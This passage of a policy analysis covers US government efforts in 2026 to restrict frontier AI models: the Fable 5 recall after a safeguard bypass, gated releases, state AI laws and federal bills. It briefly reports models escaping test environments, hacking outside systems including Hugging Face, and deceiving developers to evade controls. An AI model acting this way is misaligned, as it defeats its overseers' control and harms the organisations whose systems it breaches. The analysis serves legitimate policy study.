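Lutnick's directive required Anthropic to get approval before giving any foreign national access to the models, and the company could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. To comply, it cut off access for everyone, so a formal restriction on who could use the models became, in effect, a worldwide recall. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

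Anthropic had senior technical staff in Washington by Sunday, but the talks were at an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build such safeguards.

On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

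*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) described what the government got in return, citing a letter from Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also publicly promised designated agencies early access to any model that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test it.

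The technical fix was much narrower. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests, and reported that in over 99% of cases it blocked the technique Amazon had found. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests. Users complained that the restored model refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

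### Two accounts of the trigger

Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious the bypass was and what happened before the order. The most detailed account from the administration's side is a 13 June post on X by David Sacks, which Tom's Hardware summarised in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

| Point in dispute | Sacks | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
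| Seriousness of the bypass | It breached the barrier between a consumer product and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities | It was narrow, and gave users nothing that weaker public models could not |
| Events before the order | Officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and he refused | Officials offered only verbal evidence, and their letter did not specify the concern |
| Reason for the order | Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety, and earlier disputes played no part | The government had misunderstood the evidence |
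| Standard for a recall | A way to operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition | No developer can prevent every bypass, so this standard would stop essentially all new frontier models |

Sacks presented his post as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. He was not directly involved, having left his job as AI adviser, although he still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. Anthropic knew the events first-hand but had a great deal of money at stake.

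The two sides largely agree that officials demanded a fix or a withdrawal and that Anthropic provided neither before the directive. They disagree on whether this was a fair test of the company's attitude. If the deadline was 90 minutes, Anthropic probably could not have produced a fix in time, since the new classifier took more than two weeks of work with the government and Amazon. It could have met the deadline only by taking the model down, which it declined to do until Lutnick ordered it.

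Anthropic has published more evidence about how serious the bypass was, but all of it is the company's own account. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a software flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to at least eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, and all of them managed it. The company also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

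The administration could reply that a bypass matters more on Fable 5 than on Haiku because Fable's safeguards block much greater abilities. A method that unlocks only routine work today might unlock something worse after a few changes. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that someone would probably find a general bypass eventually. The disagreement is partly about whether to base a recall on what a bypass has already unlocked or on what a better one might unlock.

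Other reports suggest that officials were already worried about who had access to Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would get the model, many of them abroad, and later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not mentioned this suspicion in their talks about the bypass.

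If these reports are right, the recall fits Kingdon's model of policy windows quite well, because the NSA had a proposal ready and Jassy's call supplied the problem. That would help explain why the government acted so quickly, but it would also mean the bypass alone might not have led to a recall.

### OpenAI waits for approval

On the first night of the recall, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some people saw it as further punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Within two weeks the administration was restricting a model from OpenAI, a company it got on with much better.

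On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that its next model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a short list of partners. The government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Two White House offices had requested this, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards.

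OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had been showing the model to the government for a month. OpenAI had known it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer. The government was more cautious here than OpenAI, which had assessed GPT-5.6 as better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and as below the "critical" level in its safety policy.

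OpenAI wrote in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The company still went along with it as the quickest way to a broad release. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, 12 days after the preview began.

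Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the request to OpenAI that the government was not singling out Anthropic. The request is good evidence that officials had a wider concern about models with this level of hacking ability, but it does not rule out that hostility made Anthropic's treatment harsher. OpenAI got a month of talks and a delay with conditions, whereas Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline and a threat of prosecution. However, Anthropic's model was already in public use, so officials who believed the bypass was dangerous had more reason to hurry.

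The process had no published standard. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, told Politico it was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. Khan thought the Trump administration had dismissed the risks for so long that it had not hired the experts it now needed. If he was right, the government lacked the knowledge to judge these models because it had earlier been unwilling to take their risks seriously.

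### Rules that only some companies have read

In mid-July the White House launched "Gold Eagle", the cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump had requested in the June order. The order called for it to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the plans, that Gold Eagle would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly chosen their own early partners.

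The agencies completed the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. Officials went through it with selected companies on 4 August, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported some of the contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and exempts open models. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies would take part in the 30-day review, during which the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it.

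Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that were as close as possible to public release. This makes testing more informative, since an early version may behave quite differently from the one customers get. But by then the developer has finished the model and may already rely on it internally. Officials who found something alarming would also be objecting only weeks before a planned launch, when a delay is most expensive.

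The secrecy affected companies unequally. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 September that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework. The large developers had seen it, but open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. A company outside the meetings could not know whether the framework would cover its next model.

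### An accord on self-policing

Over the summer, Meta joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing incidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments. Trump's response was an agreement. On 29 September he and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump now prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the four layers of control that developers of frontier models promised to set up:

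- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not access other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

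Unlike the June order, the accord covers alignment, and it applies during training as well as after release. A company that followed it carefully might catch a misaligned model that the government's cyber tests would miss. But the accord creates no legal duty, and none of the four layers involves a government body that could block a release.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord allows for laws or regulations later. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as companies accepting responsibility. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, the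 first two layers might not have helped, since people inside OpenAI had noticed a problem and their superiors had not acted. The board committee and the outside auditor could have made more difference.

The administration used legal force over misuse but accepted a promise about misalignment. It may take misalignment less seriously, but there are other possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's incidents happened during evaluations that had reached the internet by mistake, so withdrawing a product from customers would not have prevented them. The administration had also just faced weeks of criticism over the recall. In July Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had defended the recall five weeks earlier, wrote that the United States would lose the AI race "if we bog ourselves down".

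The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public did not know about it, including which models it covered and whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. The secrecy makes it hard to judge how officials handled later releases. When a developer launches a new model without any visible dispute, officials may have tested and approved it, privately asked for changes, or never seen it.

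### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration has created de facto licensing through a combination of steps. By August the White House was setting the standards for powerful models, deciding who could use them early and controlling when companies released them. Conner thinks the recall made the voluntary scheme compulsory, because it showed every developer what the government might do to a company that refused a request.

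*What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a similar conclusion. Its author had argued when Trump signed the June order that it really set up involuntary preapproval, and the 26 June post says events proved this correct. Sacks had reportedly given Trump the same warning in May.

A White House official told CNBC in July that the government does not approve private companies' releases, that all testing is voluntary, and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". That is untrue of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Lutnick's letter required government approval and threatened penalties. It is technically true of GPT-5.6, because no law required OpenAI to wait.

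Under the June order, a developer can release its model whether or not the government has responded, whereas a licensing system would keep the model off the market until an authority approved it. OpenAI nevertheless acted as if it needed approval.

Conner attributes OpenAI's behaviour largely to the threat implied by the recall. The timing supports this, since OpenAI accepted customer-by-customer approval less than two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline. However, Axios' source said that OpenAI began working with the administration on the release before the recall. OpenAI also had other reasons to cooperate, such as gaining a say in the permanent process. The threat probably better explains why OpenAI accepted such a strict preview than why it talked to officials at all.

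An informal system like this could delay a dangerous model, but it depends heavily on the people running it. A developer will wait only if it expects officials to act against it otherwise, and it may stop expecting that after a change of administration or a few ignored requests. Conner is also concerned about favouritism. A president could hold up one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps a rival in which his family had invested, and outsiders would not know why. This matters for the deployment premise because a misaligned model from a favoured company might be approved more easily than a safe one from a company out of favour.

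Conner wants the government to keep the ability to stop a model. The article calls on Congress to consider a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto. Anthropic had already proposed a blocking power set out in law, and it repeated the request on the night of the recall.

### What officials were willing to stop

The recall shows that a government's desire for frontier AI does not always stop it from interfering with the technology. Within about a day of Jassy's call to Bessent, an administration committed to winning the AI race withdrew a leading American model from hundreds of millions of people. The United States took longer to ground the 737 MAX after its second crash. The administration also accepted diplomatic damage, as some European lawmakers began to describe Washington's control over American models as a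 "kill switch".

Officials acted because of what hackers might do with Anthropic's model, and hacking is an unusually easy danger for a government to take seriously. Bessent could picture an attack on the banks. The NSA already had staff who understood the threat, and Anthropic itself had said for two months that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. Some commentators thought the company had brought the recall on itself by describing its product almost as a weapon. Other developers may be less frank about the dangers of their models, which would give officials less reason to act next time.

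Nobody in the dispute claimed that Fable 5 had aims of its own. Its alignment was no better verified on 1 July than on 12 June, and the new classifier could not have changed that, because it screens for dangerous cyber requests and does not examine the model's aims. A general concern about unverifiable systems would also have required officials to act against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They left both on the market, though Anthropic had pointed out on the first night that GPT-5.5 could match what the bypass had produced.

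If officials really did demand safeguards that nobody could bypass, they were asking for proof that no developer could supply, which is also the difficulty with proving alignment. They ended the recall after less than three weeks, accepting a classifier that stopped one known technique over 99% of the time, along with promises of cooperation. That may well have been a sensible compromise over a narrow bypass. With an unverifiable system, though, the developer would have no specific fault to repair, so officials would have no obvious point at which to lift the ban.

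## What defeated and enacted AI bills show

A few US officials ordered the recall of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and much of what the public knows about their reasons comes from unnamed sources. Legislation leaves a better record because legislators publish drafts and vote by name, and a governor who vetoes a bill usually explains why in writing. Their choices are useful evidence of whether governments are willing to stop an AI system.

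California's SB 1047 most directly tested whether a government would stop the deployment of unverifiable AI systems. The 2024 bill would have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Both houses of the state legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### What SB 1047 would have done

State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. It also covered modified versions of those models if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Few models, if any, had reached the main threshold at the time.

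The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. These harms also included deaths or damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, so the bill covered misalignment as well as misuse.

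Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent one. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training and testing. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and let employees report dangers without punishment.

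The shutdown requirement would have applied only to training runs and to copies under the developer's control. A company that published an open-weight model would not have had to recall copies on other people's computers. Officials could not have ordered a shutdown themselves; the attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction.

The attorney general could also sue for a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. These fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, a first fine could not exceed $10 million.

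Wiener softened the bill in August 2024, partly in response to Anthropic. He replaced a planned regulator with a smaller Board of Frontier Models and dropped criminal penalties for lying to the state. He also changed the developer's duty from giving "reasonable assurance" of safety to taking "reasonable care".

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" matters a lot for unverifiable systems, because nobody can give reasonable assurance that such a system is safe. A developer might, however, take reasonable care and still end up with one. Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what others in the same business do, so if every leading developer released unverifiable models, each could cite the others in its defence.

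The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. After the August changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. So did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li. OpenAI thought regulation should come from the federal government, although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that in 2023 the company had openly advocated licensing powerful frontier models.

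The state Senate passed the original bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. In August the Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the changes by 30 to 9. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had reached that threshold in the Senate but was six votes short in the Assembly, where many members had not voted. The legislature did not override the veto, and it has not overridden one in more than four decades.

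### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom said the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, so strict standards would apply even to a large system's basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, but he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

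Many of the bill's supporters blamed the veto on industry pressure. Companies had lobbied against the bill, and less than two weeks before the veto Newsom had publicly worried about a chilling effect on the industry. Most of the world's leading AI companies are in California and pay taxes there. But the same lobbying had failed to stop the bill in either house, and Newsom signed other AI bills that month, including one requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Pressure may have been decisive, but nobody can tell from the veto alone, because Newsom could have reached the same decision after reading Li's objections.

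Governor Newsom's objection to size thresholds was reasonable. In December 2024, three months after he vetoed SB 1047, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which performed about as well as leading American models of the time. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. That is a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047, so a law based on that threshold would not have covered V3.

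However, a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it excludes more small developers. If the size threshold had been his main objection, he should have rejected SB 53 as well, though he may have thought a crude threshold mattered less in a law that mostly required disclosure.

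Later events best fit the idea that Newsom wanted a narrower law and was willing to wait for it. On the day of the veto, he announced that Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the computer scientist Jennifer Chayes would lead a group of experts advising on new legislation. The group published its final report in June 2025. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

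Industry pressure may also have played a part, since a narrower law was the easiest for the companies to accept. Either explanation suggests that the governor was willing to make developers disclose what they were doing about catastrophic risk, but not to forbid them to release a model that nobody had yet seen cause harm.

### What California and New York enacted

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it, and regularly send the state a summary of risks from models they use internally. The law also protects whistleblowers. Before the final vote, legislators removed a provision for annual outside audits starting in 2030.

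New York's RAISE Act changed even more. Like SB 1047, the bill that state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores wrote forbade developers to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It passed in June 2025 by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with language modelled on SB 53. The new version, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban on release and cuts the maximum fines by 90%.

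| Bill | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Shutdown capability | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of training cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 (law) | No | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Yes | No | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
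| RAISE Act as amended (law) | No | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

Neither law lets officials block a release. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published rules, but the developer writes those rules and can change them if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. A company could admit in its framework that it cannot verify a model's alignment, release the model anyway, and comply with the law.

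Disclosure might still help. An official who wanted to stop a model would have a public statement of what its developer had promised to check, and an employee who knew about a broken promise could report it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which Cuéllar co-authored, points out that much depends on how the state enforces the law and that its choices could influence other governments.

Illinois has since passed its own law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Large majorities of legislators in California and New York had voted to ban unreasonably risky releases, but both governors rejected the ban. Governors answer to the whole state and worry about losing employers, while a legislator can vote for a strict bill knowing that the governor may soften it. The votes may therefore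 overstate how many legislators would have accepted the consequences of a ban.

### The fight over state laws

Congress came close to blocking state AI laws before most of them took effect. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes. LawAI describes the moratorium as replacing state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

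On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

The near-unanimous vote exaggerates how much senators agreed on regulating AI. Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and the moratorium was clearly going to lose. Many opponents were defending state laws on children's safety or on the use of artists' voices, which have little to do with frontier models. The vote is good evidence that senators will not stop states from regulating AI when Congress offers nothing in return, but much weaker evidence that they would block a model themselves.

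Supporters of an override tried again that autumn but failed to get one into the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so supporters returned to Congress, where members began to offer federal safety rules in exchange for an override.

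The sponsors of one such bargain defended it in an FAQ from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Their bill would set one national standard but let state attorneys general help enforce it, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". This is a good answer to the worry that a federal agency might neglect its job, but only Congress could write a stricter rule. Suppose, for illustration, that Congress, California and New York each have an independent 20% chance of banning the release of unverifiable systems in the next few years. The chance that at least one does so is 49% (1 − 0.8³), compared with 20% if only Congress may try. A ban in California alone could affect the whole country because several leading developers are based there.

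### What the federal bills of 2026 would allow

Members of Congress proposed increasingly strong powers over the course of 2026.

| Proposal | Strongest power for officials | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Fine developers up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety rules | Draft, since narrowed into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced, then revised |
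| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Order a developer to shut down or limit a model in an emergency | Introduced, not passed |
| Senate talks (September) | Block the release of some models judged unsafe | No agreement |
| SAFE AI Act (December) | Test models inside companies, block releases and limit the pace of development | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Refuse the approval a model needs before release | Introduced |

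Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks much like those California requires. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also override for three years state laws on the development of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate their use. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group for AI safety, called the override a "generational mistake" and ran advertisements against it in Massachusetts.

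State laws count it as a reportable incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition omitted this kind of deception, which matters for misalignment, but was broader than the state laws in that an incident did not have to cause actual harm. LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a version with a narrower override and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

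The sponsors moved in that direction with the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that they introduced it on 23 July, with equal numbers of Republican and Democratic sponsors, and that it went to two House committees. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, calls it a visibility bill with "a big stick attached". The bill restored the reporting of deception, at least when the deception happens outside a test designed to look for it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It also narrowed the override of state law to rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

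The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes an emergency power that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from causes that include a model escaping its developer's control. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A developer that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of $10 million per violation per day.

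The bill is stronger than any state law, and it covers internal use, so it reaches models that a developer has not released. According to the text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, an order would also normally extend to versions made by further training the banned model. But the bill would not work well against an unverifiable system, because the Secretary would have to show that the risk was present or impending, and a lack of evidence that a model is safe does not show that. According to the summary, such an order would also be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The law could therefore rule out improvised methods that might have worked faster.

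The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to assess their safety measures at least twice a year. The assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk that remains after mitigation. A developer that failed would have to say what it planned to do about the problems, but failing would not by itself keep the model off the market. The assessors would refer a model to the Secretary only if they thought catastrophe was imminent. Developers could not make an assessor's fee depend on the result, but they would choose which assessor to hire. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

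Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in the same week, days after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control. Fines would reach $2 million a day for having no switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order. The bill would extend the government's reach, because an order achieves little if the developer cannot carry it out. But it is designed for models that are already misbehaving, so a well-behaved model of unknown alignment would stay in use.

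*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with a critical mass of support. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could police themselves, and Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, was promoting a bill he wrote with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control, and would forbid developers to deploy a model without taking part in the testing.

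### The Senate talks

Meanwhile, Senate leaders were discussing whether to let the government block model releases. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on 11 September that the proposal under discussion would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give the federal courts a role in disputes. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, named the negotiators as Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under the bill, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. The bill would override state laws.

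Even the Republican leader and the senator who had championed the moratorium were willing to discuss such a power. But the reports relied on aides, a lobbyist and another unnamed source. The negotiators had published no text, had not settled how much power the government would have, and disagreed over who should run the tests. Cruz separately blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. His refusal is poor evidence of how the other 99 senators would have voted, though a committee chairman's refusal can be enough to stop a bill.

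Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would shift some of the burden of proof to the developer, but as with SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, it is much easier to prove that a developer took reasonable steps than to prove that a model is safe.

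### Stronger drafts after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and their proposals became stricter. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had already published a plan for catastrophic risks before the election, on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers.

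Two more proposals followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which the article calls a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system for advanced models. Of all the federal proposals, it comes closest to putting the burden of proof on the developer.

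The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of research. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other rules would take effect only after 18 months. At METR's current estimate, AI models' time horizons double five times in that time, a 32-fold increase.

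Republican support shrank as the proposals became stronger. Six House members, three from each party, backed the June draft. By December, the SAFE AI Act was the only bipartisan bill of the three, and it had one Republican sponsor. Obernolte had not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan was still talking to him. This may be partly because Democrats no longer offered to override state laws in return.

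### Prospects in the next Congress

When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, Democrats will control both houses and have the power to issue subpoenas (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Sponsors who have to reintroduce their bills in January have reason to think voters care about AI. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The question did not separate AI from data centres, so some of those voters may have been thinking about the effect of data centres on their electricity bills.

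Senate Democrats want to move quickly on AI, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026). In a letter published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the candidates for party leader to provide a "day-one plan". He wanted models to be independently evaluated, but did not ask for a requirement that they be approved before release. He also wanted a special committee on AI and consideration of a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control.

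Hickenlooper's letter put the Democrats' possible total at 56 seats. Most bills need 60 votes to end a filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to change the filibuster, lost the leadership contest to Chuck Schumer. Trump could veto any bill that passed. Overriding him would take two-thirds of the House and 67 votes in a full Senate, including at least 11 Republicans.

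A bill would have much better prospects if Trump were willing to sign it. He said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that his administration already has "tremendous" power over the companies. He might accept a law that confirmed this power, and the MONITOR Act would in some ways formalise what his officials already do. But it would also bind them to a process that courts could review, which he may like less. A modest law on disclosure and testing looks more likely in 2027 than mandatory approval, unless something changes Republicans' minds.

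### Predicting a legislature's response to a disaster

Most bills fail, but many of them pass on a later attempt. In 1936, an observer could easily have concluded that Congress would never pass the drug safety bill it adopted in 1938, after the elixir deaths.

Suppose a legislature is equally likely to be responsive or unresponsive to danger. After a disaster, a responsive one has an 80% chance of passing a strong law and an unresponsive one 10%. Before any disaster, the chances are 15% and 5% respectively. If a strong bill then fails before a disaster, the probability that the legislature is responsive falls only from 50% to 47% (0.85 ÷ 1.80), and the chance of a strong law after a disaster falls from 45% to 43%. These numbers are invented, but under any similar assumptions the failure would be weak evidence of what the legislature would do after a disaster, because both kinds usually reject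 strong bills before one.

The defeat of SB 1047 is somewhat more informative than this, because the bill reached the governor and he explained his veto. But he vetoed it in 2024, before any AI model had broken into another company's computers. Proposals in Congress went from fines to mandatory approval in six months of 2026, during which several such incidents became public. The election also contributed to this shift, so it is hard to say how much of it the incidents caused.

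Enacted laws are better evidence than defeated bills of what governments will accept without a disaster, and so far governments have accepted disclosure requirements. Under California's and New York's current laws, officials could learn about an unverifiable system and fine its developer for describing it dishonestly, but they could not keep it off the market.

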